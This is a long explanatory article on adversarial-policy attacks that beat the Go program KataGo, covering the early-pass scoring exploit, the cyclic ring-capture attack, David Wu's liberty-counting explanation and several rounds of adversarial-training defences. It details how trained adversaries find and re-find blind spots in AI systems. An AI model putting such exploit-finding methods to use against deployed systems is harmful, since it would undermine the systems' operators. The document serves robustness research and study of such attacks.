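# How Go players, KataGo's developer and AI researchers received Adam Gleave's attacks on Go programs, and how he replied

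## The Go programs, the attacks and the people involved

In November 2022 Adam Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Tony Wang, a researcher at MIT, and seven colleagues published a method for beating KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program that plays Go badly and whose only purpose is to make KataGo blunder, which it does in nearly every game. Go players, KataGo's developer and other AI researchers have argued ever since over what those wins prove. Many players dismissed the first attack as a scoring trick, but the second, which captures large ring-shaped groups of stones, was harder to dismiss.

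### Go and KataGo

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group is then removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

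A player with nothing useful left to do may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, each side then counts its stones plus the empty points that only its stones border, and White gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second. Before counting, people playing each other agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them. Computer rules have to determine the score without this agreement.

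David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, is the creator and primary developer of KataGo, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*. He is known online as lightvector, icosaplex and hexahedron. KataGo builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reported that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier program of the same kind, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while ELF had needed thousands of them for two weeks.

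KataGo has a neural network with two main outputs. One, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being the move to play. The other, the value network, estimates who is winning. On top of these sits a search, which reads ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, standing at position x, the search steps to the move c with the highest score on this formula:

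V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average of the value estimates found so far for positions after that move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, S counts the positions already in that part of the tree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has explored little. At the opponent's turns, the search takes the reply that looks worst for KataGo. After examining a set number of positions, called visits, KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits. The search corrects the networks, but the networks also guide the search, so a mistake shared by the policy and value outputs can persist even after a lot of reading ahead.

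All of KataGo's training data come from self-play. The policy network learns to predict the moves the search chose, and the value network learns to predict who won. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training examples for the networks. Some extra outputs, such as a prediction of which player will own each point at the end of the game, only speed up the learning.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the best KataGo network they could confidently rate plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move. They inferred the second figure from a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, the original KataGo was slightly stronger than the final ELF, and the team measured newer networks against the original. This reasoning assumes that strength at this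 level is transitive, so that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first would also beat the third. The assumption is slightly awkward because the paper is about a player that breaks this pattern, but for ordinary games it is hard to see how the conclusion could be wrong.

### Why self-play looked safe

Go is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Self-play training therefore rewards each copy of the program for finding the other's mistakes, so one would expect any easy exploit to turn up early, lose the program some games and disappear. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Work on image classifiers gave some further reason to expect robustness, since training them on hostile inputs takes a lot of computation but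 does make them harder to fool.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the later study of defences, gives further reasons why Go ought to be a favourable case for defence. Vision systems and language models struggle to surpass people even in average performance, whereas Go programs are far ahead. In some other fields, making a system more resistant to attack reduces its ordinary accuracy, but a zero-sum game has no such fundamental trade-off.

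Real self-play, unlike the idealised kind, need not converge. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a program that only plays itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that real games such as Go grow more transitive as skill rises. If that is right, such cycles should mainly affect weak programs and should mostly have disappeared by KataGo's level.

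Everyone close to the programs knew they had flaws. Go programs have long misread ladders, which are chases across the board and often the first tactic a beginner learns, so Wu fed KataGo the output of a separate hard-coded ladder reader. For some very difficult openings, he added a large collection of variations to the training. These repairs worked, but each required someone to know about the flaw first.

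Game theorists define a player's exploitability as how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than if both sides played perfectly. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so no one can compute this figure for KataGo. But researchers can train an opponent against KataGo, and the opponent's results give a lower bound.

### From goalkeepers to Go

Gleave had already used this kind of attack on weaker AI systems. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that played two-player sports such as penalty kicks and sumo wrestling. A team at OpenAI had trained the robots by self-play. The attackers could change what a robot saw only by moving their own simulated bodies in front of it.

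Their goalkeeper fell into a contorted heap without trying to reach the ball, and the kicker missed or sometimes fell over too. In December 2020 Gleave stressed to Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, that the kicker wasn't failing merely because it saw something odd, since a goalkeeper making random movements looked much the same and had no such effect. The team also blindfolded the kicker by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed value. It then did quite well against the collapsed goalkeeper but terribly against a normal one. The adversaries trained for no more than 20 million time steps, compared with at least 500 million for the victims. Further training protected a victim against one particular adversary, but the same method then found another.

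Gleave's explanation was that self-play explores only a small part of the possible ways to play. He acknowledged that the agents he had attacked were not at champion level, and said it was an open question whether such an attack would work on a system like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten top professionals. He suspected that it would work on a network playing without search. He expected it to be "much harder" with search, because the adversary would have to fool the program even after it had looked ahead to the consequences.

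Michael Dennis, a co-author of both papers, inspired the Go project by devising a board position that KataGo handled badly. The Go paper includes a hand-made example in which Black wins by following one rule, which is to connect two of its separated groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, it loses as Black 40 percent of the time. Composed positions prove little about real games, since a strong player can prevent them from arising. A serious attack would have to start from an empty board and use legal moves.

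### How the adversary learns

The team trained the adversary by what they call victim-play instead of self-play. The adversary repeatedly played a version of KataGo whose network never changed, and it learned only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The adversary also needed a different search method. A self-play program can use its own policy network to predict the opponent's replies, because it is playing against itself. Those predictions would be wrong against KataGo, so at each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary draws a move from KataGo's policy network instead. Tony Wang invented this search and ran many of the experiments, while Gleave managed the project and suggested the training schedule. The method is known to be inaccurate because it models KataGo as if it did not read ahead. A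 more faithful version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The team used that version mainly to study how much a better model of KataGo helps.

All this requires some access to the victim. The adversary may give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but it may not look at the weights, the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and KataGo is free to download. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

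A newly initialised network would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little about winning, so the team trained the adversary against progressively stronger opponents. They took these from KataGo's training history, all of which is public. The adversary that found the first attack first played a network from about a quarter of the way through that history and moved to the next once it was winning more than half its games. The schedule for the second attack began much further back and had 28 stages. It worked up to the strongest network, then raised that network's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. In most of those later stages, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to advance. It also learned something from the games it lost, through the extra outputs it had inherited from KataGo's design.

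Training the first adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research, and training the second took about 2,200. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881, so the attacks used 0.13 and 14 percent of that figure. With enough computing, one could train a better KataGo, but Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack even if somebody managed it with little computing. They wanted an opponent that wins by finding a particular weakness. The sign of such an opponent is a circle in the results, in which it beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats it.

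KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the second adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the first by more than 250, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also put the second adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It kept predicting its opponents' moves as though it faced KataGo, which may have handicapped it. But the team doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

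Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the objection that freezing the victim's weights is unfair. If somebody could wipe his memory after every game of chess and play him again and again, he said, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something incredibly stupid. Unlike a person, KataGo with fixed weights cannot think about a ridiculous loss before the next game. But people normally use such programs with fixed weights, so the test is realistic for the software, whether or not the comparison with humans is fair.

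### The paper and its versions

Arguments about "the KataGo paper" can become confused because it changed a great deal in nine months, and some early criticism concerns an attack that later versions no longer put first.

- 1 November 2022: the first version appears. It contains only the pass attack, in which KataGo passes too early and loses on the count.
- Late November 2022: news of the cyclic attack on ring-shaped groups begins to spread. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from the following year, dates the announcement to that month without giving a day.
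- January 2023: a revision adds the cyclic attack, a full account of the scoring rules, and a list of known failures of Go programs that draws largely on conversations with Wu.
- February 2023: a second revision has a stronger adversary and reports that a human can carry out the attack unaided. The human was Kellin Pelrine, a researcher at McGill University and FAR.AI and the team's Go expert.
- July 2023: a third revision covers Wu's attempt to train the weakness out of KataGo and the team's reply to it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) publishes the paper the same month.
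- June 2024: Tom Tseng, Euan McLean, Pelrine, Wang and Gleave release the study of defences, which the AAAI conference publishes in 2025.

The paper's title also changed. In the abstract of the 2022 workshop version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) claimed a win rate above 50 percent against a KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The press repeated the qualifier, as in Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player*. The cyclic attack then kept working when KataGo had enough search to play, by the team's estimate, well above any human, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) titled the conference paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Pelrine is listed as an author on the conference paper but not on the workshop version. The explanation of the wins also changed, from KataGo ending the game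 prematurely in the workshop abstract to KataGo making "serious blunders" in the conference abstract.

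## Whether the first attack won only on a scoring technicality

In the pass attack, the adversary takes a corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo's networks rate the game as won, so KataGo passes. The adversary also passes, which ends the game, and the adversary wins by the computer's count. Most Go players looking at the final board would say that KataGo won by a huge margin.

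### One position counted in two ways

In an invented game, the adversary plays Black and KataGo plays White. The game ends after 150 moves without a capture, so each side has 75 stones on the 361-point board. Black holds a corner with 20 stones and 30 empty points. Its other 55 stones are scattered through White's area, where none could escape capture.

Human players would agree that those 55 stones are dead and take them off. White then has 75 stones, 236 empty points and the komi of 6.5, for a total of 317.5. Black has 20 stones and 30 empty points, for a total of 50.

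Under Tromp-Taylor, the computer ruleset the team used, the dead stones stay on the board and count as alive. Black now gets 105 points, from 75 stones and 30 empty points. White gets 81.5, from 75 stones and the komi. This assumes that every empty area on White's side touches both colours, so the 181 empty points there count for neither player. If White had walled off 24 of them before passing, it would have won by half a point.

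The real games look much like this. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its networks predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, even though it was one move from losing by about 86.

### The Go players' case

Many of the first objections appeared in the thread that xutw21 started on Reddit's r/MachineLearning in November 2022. A commenter who gave their rank as 6 dan, a strong amateur level, called the work "completely worthless research" and an insult to Go players. They said they had never heard of the Tromp-Taylor ruleset and that anyone decent at Go would award KataGo these games at a glance. Another commenter, picardythird, objected to Gleave's description of Tromp-Taylor as the standard for evaluating Go programs. They wrote that researchers sometimes use it because it makes scoring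 easy to automate, but that people play by Chinese or Japanese rules. They also compared the paper to a long bug report, arguing that any program misbehaves in some rare case and a developer can patch it.

On the Online-Go forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) began with the worry that people might use the trick to climb the server's rankings. The worry soon faded, since every ruleset on the server includes a stage for removing dead stones. A user who tried the automatic scorer under Chinese rules found that it counted such a game correctly, and concluded that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset rather than KataGo. A former moderator remembered a similar trick from a couple of years earlier, when a cheat with several accounts found a way to provoke a bot into passing too soon. The moderator shut down the related bots for a few days, and the fix was fairly easy.

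Besides custom, the objection has practical grounds. Capturing stones that both sides accept as dead gains a player nothing under Chinese rules and loses points under Japanese rules. One Online-Go user pointed out that KataGo would be tedious to play against and worse for analysing games if it captured every dead stone before passing. Some readers interested in AI safety even counted the result in KataGo's favour, because they thought it had done what its human users want instead of playing for a score that is merely convenient for computers.

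This seems right to me, or at least to anyone who has had to play out a finished game, as a point about what makes a good Go program. Whether it explains the losses depends on what KataGo had been trained to do.

### What KataGo trained on

Gleave replied on Reddit under the name ARGleave. He explained that KataGo supports many rulesets and that its network receives the current one as an input. Wu's 2019 paper describes self-play under a slightly modified form of Tromp-Taylor. Wu had used Tromp-Taylor itself, as Gleave's team did, for the test matches against ELF and Leela Zero, another open-source program. KataGo also has a "friendly" setting that makes it pass sooner for the benefit of human opponents. Gleave's team had turned off this setting and other features that encourage passing, which made KataGo harder to exploit.

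Wang and colleagues report that one of them, a weak beginner, tried to copy the adversary's play by hand and failed against KataGo as configured for their tests. The same approach worked against NeuralZ06, a KataGo bot on the KGS server that plays without search and had friendly passing on, and the beginner won by 18.5 points. Simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board, also did much worse than the trained adversary, and they usually won only because of the komi. Scattering dead stones across the board is therefore not enough to beat KataGo under the test settings, so the adversary must have learned something more specific about when KataGo passes.

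### The pass-alive exception and Kellin Pelrine

In xutw21's thread, Kellin Pelrine, who was not yet a co-author, pressed Gleave on the rules. He doubted that KataGo had ever trained under the full Tromp-Taylor rules. Because a human seemed able to copy the attack easily, he suspected that it exploited how the rules were documented or implemented more than the model itself. Wu's paper appeared to prove him right, since it described a modification under which players in training did not have to capture dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory. Pelrine thought this was the entire exploit, because KataGo had learned under rules that removed the dead stones and Gleave's team had then tested it under rules that left them on the board.

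But the exception is very narrow, because the training rules remove dead stones only from pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes on every turn. Territory is pass-alive if all the owner's groups around it are, and if every point inside, except at most one, is next to such a group. KataGo's large, loosely held areas in these games don't qualify, because Black could capture the white stones if White kept passing. If White's groups in the invented game are equally loose, the 55 black stones stay on the board under the training rules too, and White still loses by 105 to 81.5.

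Pelrine then noticed that Black's corner isn't pass-alive either, and asked whether both sides should end up with no territory, so that White wins on komi. Gleave answered that the exception only decides which stones come off the board. Black's corner counts as territory because it contains no white stones. A single white stone there, even one with no chance of surviving, would have stopped it from counting. In the invented game, if one of White's 75 stones were moved into the corner so that all the empty points there touched both colours, White would win by 81.5 to 75.

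This persuaded Pelrine that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules". He had also found places in the games where two moves in a row would capture something and change a group's status, in shapes that could easily come up in normal play. He suggested that KataGo might have learned to give away territory it didn't need when it was ahead, and then also gave away territory it did need. Gleave thought this quite possible. KataGo mainly maximises its chance of winning, and its estimate of that chance was usually above 99.9 percent when it made the losing pass. By the January 2023 revision, Pelrine was a co-author.

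Other critics also revised their objections. One Go player had argued in another online discussion that the attack worked only because the training and test rules differed, but withdrew the claim after looking up what pass-alive means. Another had written that KataGo simply plays by human rules, but later added that the situation was less clear than it had first seemed.

A subtler objection survived, which was that a program can train under a rule without learning much about it if the positions where the rule matters almost never arise. A Reddit commenter, Background-Try3987, claimed that KataGo's estimated win rate decided about 90 percent of the training games, and that in the rest the losing side usually kept playing until there was no room left, by which time its opponent had captured most of the dead stones. If so, KataGo would have seen few boards on which a pass turned a won game into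 a lost one. Another commenter, ummicantthinkof1, added that search might have refuted the trick during training, in which case KataGo would never have played that line and the policy network would have had little chance to learn the refutation.

One of Gleave's co-authors replied that the network trains to imitate the search, so it trains to reproduce whatever the search discovers. That is true of the method, but it does not show that the network learned what the search found, and the losses suggest that it didn't. The objection probably explains well how the weakness arose, but it is a less convincing defence of KataGo, because the weakness is still there whatever its cause. Gleave conceded that the attack was "a little contrived". He was interested in why self-play had failed to find and fix the weakness, and whether it might be missing subtler ones.

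### How much search stops the attack

The objection about search was more serious. PC_Screen, another commenter in the Reddit thread, proposed two simple fixes, which were to let KataGo examine 100 or more positions per move or to stop it from passing too early. A cheap graphics card could examine 100 positions in half a second. Another critic complained that the team had broken one component, the policy network, and was drawing conclusions about a system designed to search.

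Gleave called that criticism fair. He also conceded that the attack's win rate fell to 10 percent above 100 visits. He did not know whether search had removed the weakness or only made it harder for the adversary to find. He wrote that enough search might protect KataGo, but he expected this to take closer to 1,600 visits than 100. He reasoned that a search can rarely reach the end of the game, so it relies on the value network's evaluation of the positions where it stops. If that evaluation is badly wrong, he argued, more search should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

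The disputed figure was the attack's win rate against KataGo at 64 visits. The abstract in the Reddit post put it above 50 percent, and the one on Wang and colleagues' workshop page put it above 80 percent. Both abstracts called KataGo "near-superhuman" with that much search, and the first version of the paper estimated that it would rank among the world's top 20 players.

Wu, writing as icosaplex, called the research good and interesting overall but disputed this label. He argued that if 64 visits is about the minimum for superhuman play in familiar positions, one should expect KataGo to need more in the adversary's extremely unfamiliar ones. KataGo was then using about 1,500 visits for the self-play moves it recorded for training, and it typically uses millions in serious matches. Still, Wu would not have been very surprised if the team had managed to scale the attack up to 1,500 visits.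 He was at least as curious whether some extra training on such positions would protect KataGo broadly or only against that one adversary.

According to a user of the Discord server where many computer-Go developers talk, Wu then tried to reproduce the result and could not. The policy network alone tended to pass in the adversary's positions, but even a tiny amount of search stopped this. Wu reportedly thought a bug in the code for running KataGo's matches might explain the difference.

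The team's later tests mostly support him. For the January 2023 revision, Wang and colleagues ran the pass attack again with settings closer to those of real matches. Without search, KataGo still lost 1,047 of 1,048 games. It lost 87.8 percent with 8 visits but only 8 percent with 16, and from 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. Even the result at 8 visits required the adversary to run KataGo's full search inside its own. With a method that needed less computation, it won only about 15 percent. FAR AI's later summary, *Pass attack*, puts the limit at around 8 visits. The claim about 64 visits therefore did not hold under the new settings, and Gleave's guess of 1,600 was far too high for this attack. KataGo could still be beaten well above that number, however, since the cyclic attack went on to win most of its games against 10 million visits.

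### Forbidding the early pass

The team had already tried PC_Screen's other fix. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, which confirms that it had been winning only through the early passes. The change hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. In later tests, the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

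The rule did make KataGo as tiresome to play as the Go players had predicted. Games against the adversary grew from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. The rule also introduced a new weakness, because the right move in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, is often to pass, and the modified KataGo wasn't allowed to. One adversary that the team trained against this modified version learned to set up such standoffs, though it lost to the ordinary KataGo.

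A similar bug may have existed in another program. Without that possibility, "bug report" would be a harsh but reasonable description of the first paper. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues had attacked a private replica of AlphaZero with a closely related method, and Wang and colleagues cite their win rate as 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues described a glitch in how the program evaluated passes at the end of the game, which a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought sounded very similar to the pass attack. The commenter expected that a little more training would fix the glitch, and wondered whether Timbers and colleagues would then have moved past this easier attack and found the cyclic attack too.

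Gleave's team got past the scoring technicality, because blocking the early pass forced the next adversary to find another way to win. The user who started the Online-Go thread had written that they would love to see a "true" adversarial attack on KataGo, but weren't sure one was possible. On 30 November 2022 they added a note to the opening post announcing much better attacks.

### The conference reviews

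The team had also submitted the paper to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a user called kvasir described the early reviews as negative. Kvasir wrote that the authors were promising new experiments but that the paper did not look on track for acceptance. Kvasir also warned against reading too much into early reviews, since authors can revise a paper considerably. In a later post, kvasir reported that the conference had rejected the paper. Kvasir did not say in either post what the reviewers disliked, so the rejection is weak evidence about the scoring dispute. Wang and colleagues published the paper at ICML the following summer, with the cyclic attack as its main result.

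## The attack on ring-shaped groups, David Wu's explanation and KataGo's repairs

The cyclic attack wins by capturing a huge group of KataGo's stones, which puts the adversary ahead under any rules, so the scoring objection doesn't apply.

### How the attack works

The adversary first builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. The adversary then plays loosely around the outside, so that the ring is caught between an inner and an outer group, and slowly fills the ring's liberties. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring by connecting it to another group or by capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

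The recipe in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* calls for an inner group with just enough space to live. The adversary often succeeds with an inner group that a good player would consider dead, because that group only has to survive until the ring is captured.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo examined 1,600 positions per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo, which may have made KataGo more likely to ignore moves there. The outer encirclement began at move 74 and took more than 100 moves. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it missed the move and lost the ring.

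In such games KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured, when it can no longer be saved.

### How often it wins

The adversary won more often as the team kept training it. In late 2022 the team reported a win rate of 72.6 percent against KataGo at 2,048 visits, and the abstract of Wang and colleagues' January 2023 revision reports more than 77 percent against KataGo with search. By February a stronger adversary was winning about 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits. All these figures are for the same KataGo network, released in June 2022.

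Gleave's July 2023 post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, gives the attack's win rate as 94 percent in one place and 96 percent in another, while the paper's abstract gives "more than 97". The figures are consistent because they come from different tests. An earlier stage of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of the computation that went into KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that could not pass early. The finished adversary, trained with 14 percent, won 95.7 percent against that version and 97.3 percent against the ordinary KataGo. KataGo had 4,096 visits in all three tests.

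KataGo lost 82 percent of its games with 1 million visits and 72 percent with 10 million. The team played only 50 games at each setting, so the true loss rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent would be remarkable, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that an earlier adversary had won and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The finished adversary had trained against KataGo with much more search and learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's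 wins. Even with a billion visits per move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions the team tested from the finished adversary's games.

Go players noticed how this attack differed from the first. In the Online-Go thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, which had begun with worries about a scoring trick, one user said the new result was "like a redemption story" but added that the researchers had mostly deserved the earlier harsh words. Another still thought "reliably" was a bit strong for a 72.6 percent win rate. Others started working out how to make KataGo build a ring, and one soon posted a win under Japanese rules over a KataGo bot running 50 visits.

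### Wu's explanation

David Wu's explanation starts with the design of KataGo's network, which is convolutional. Each layer calculates its values for a point from the previous layer's values for that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves one point per layer, and Wu compared this to a game of telephone.

Wu suggested in early 2023 that the network learns to count liberties by passing messages along a group. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a count of four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches any given stone by only one route. In a ring, the messages can travel back to where they started, and the network counts the same liberties again unless it keeps track of what it has already counted.

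Suppose KataGo's ring has 6 liberties and the adversary's outer group has 7. If both sides fill each other's liberties, the adversary needs six moves and KataGo needs seven, so KataGo loses the race even if it moves first. It should connect the ring to a safe group while it still can. But if the network counts every liberty twice, the ring appears to have 12, and KataGo seems to have five moves to spare. It takes a few points elsewhere while the adversary fills a liberty, and the apparent count drops to 10. When that count first drops below 7, the ring has only 3 real liberties left. This would explain why KataGo stays confident for a long time and then suddenly loses that confidence.

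The essay's author doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, and that he had edited positions to test whether the ring was the cause. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or were shared with the inner group.

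Wang and colleagues ran a similar test inside the network. They changed or moved one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the best move and the safety of every group the same. A few of the network's internal signals changed sharply at layer 26, and the same signals differed between the old network and one that had trained on rings. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect. These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, because a network could misread rings in some other way.

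A user in the Online-Go thread noticed that KataGo also failed to kill the adversary's rings, and started complicated fights when it could simply have captured them. This fits Wu's account, because overcounting liberties would make a ring look too safe whoever owned it, though the user called it the opposite mistake.

Wu was over 70 percent confident that his account was broadly right, or at least that convolutions and a shortage of examples were the main reason. He estimated that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting method that fails only on such rings would barely affect KataGo's results in self-play, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one. Small rings, such as the stones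 around a single empty point, are common enough for the network to learn directly.

### The same weakness in other programs

The team also tested the adversary against two other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. During these games it still predicted its opponents' moves as though they were KataGo.

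Winning 3.5 percent of games against ELF would normally take a very strong player. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should win 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of their games, which comes to 3.5 percent when d is about 576. The world's top player was then rated 3,828, so someone who beat that player 3.5 percent of the time would be rated about 3,250. One of the authors, commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gave 3,245 and noted that this would rank among the world's top 250. ELF is stronger than any human, so the adversary's rating should be higher still. Yet amateurs beat the adversary, so its few wins must come from a specific weakness in ELF.

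Wu had also checked Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another program of this type, on test positions, and all of them badly misjudged rings. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought the adversary didn't win more against other programs because it had memorised KataGo's habits. Other programs choose differently among moves that look about equally good, so they may spoil the trap by chance. The adversary even makes mistakes in winning positions that KataGo happens not to punish. This seems a better explanation than that the other programs judge rings correctly, since they misjudge the same positions.

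### Training KataGo on rings

In November 2022 Wu asked whether KataGo's weakness was like that of image classifiers, which can train on one set of misleading pictures and remain just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. He thought KataGo might be able to learn each kind of attack until nothing obvious remained, because the attacks so far had fallen into clear categories, such as passing and rings. The network would need only a roughly right idea of how to judge rings, since search could work out the rest.

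Wu began testing this in mid-December by starting some of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. He spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. At first, these positions appeared in about 0.08 percent of games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* explains that Wu added more positions as players found new kinds of ring, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

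The network learned gradually. In one test position, the probability it gave to the correct move rose from 2 to 7.8 percent over three successive networks, according to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. It seemed to learn the last steps of a capture first, then the earlier moves that lead to it.

By May 2023 Wu's repair training worked well against the original adversary, which won only 5.9 percent of its games even when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired networks, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but now in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. It had also become worse at beating the old KataGo, and its win rate fell from 97 to 56 percent. The team estimated that reaching 90 percent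 against the repaired network might take around 10,000 GPU-days, several times the compute used for the original attack.

The follow-up study tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. Its main results, with those for May 2023, were:

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
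| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Atari attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Atari attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
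| Vision transformer | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had trained on rings for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network, yet it still lost most of its games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. The team then trained another adversary, which made a larger, longer ring and won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

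FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The delay lets the adversary save a group that should have died. Wu found that the network's outputs stayed the same when he changed the version of the repetition rule, even though the rule decided the result. The shape is common in ordinary games, where the rule rarely matters, so he guessed that the network had learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and KataGo avoids it more easily with extra search.

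For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but the next adversary usually found another version of the ring. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

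The team also trained a new adversary against the final KataGo, using less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. Its method was called the atari attack, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its stones in atari around a ring with loose connections. It then threatens to cut those connections, and each time KataGo repairs one, the ring loses liberties. According to FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, another adversary, which passed during the opening, won 91.5 percent at 512 visits. Both nearly stopped winning at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had provided some protection. But the adversary from the ninth round kept winning at much higher visit counts.

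### Whether convolutions are to blame

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had suspected in 2023 that convolutions were the problem. He compared Wu's repairs to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges elsewhere. The team replied that this was possible, although networks whose layers each covered larger neighbourhoods had done no better. Those networks had been trained on KataGo's old games, which made the result hard to interpret.

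For a cleaner test, the team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which each layer can combine information from distant parts of the board. The program learned entirely from its own games. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* estimates that at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the strongest professionals. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it occasionally, and a retrained one beat it in most games.

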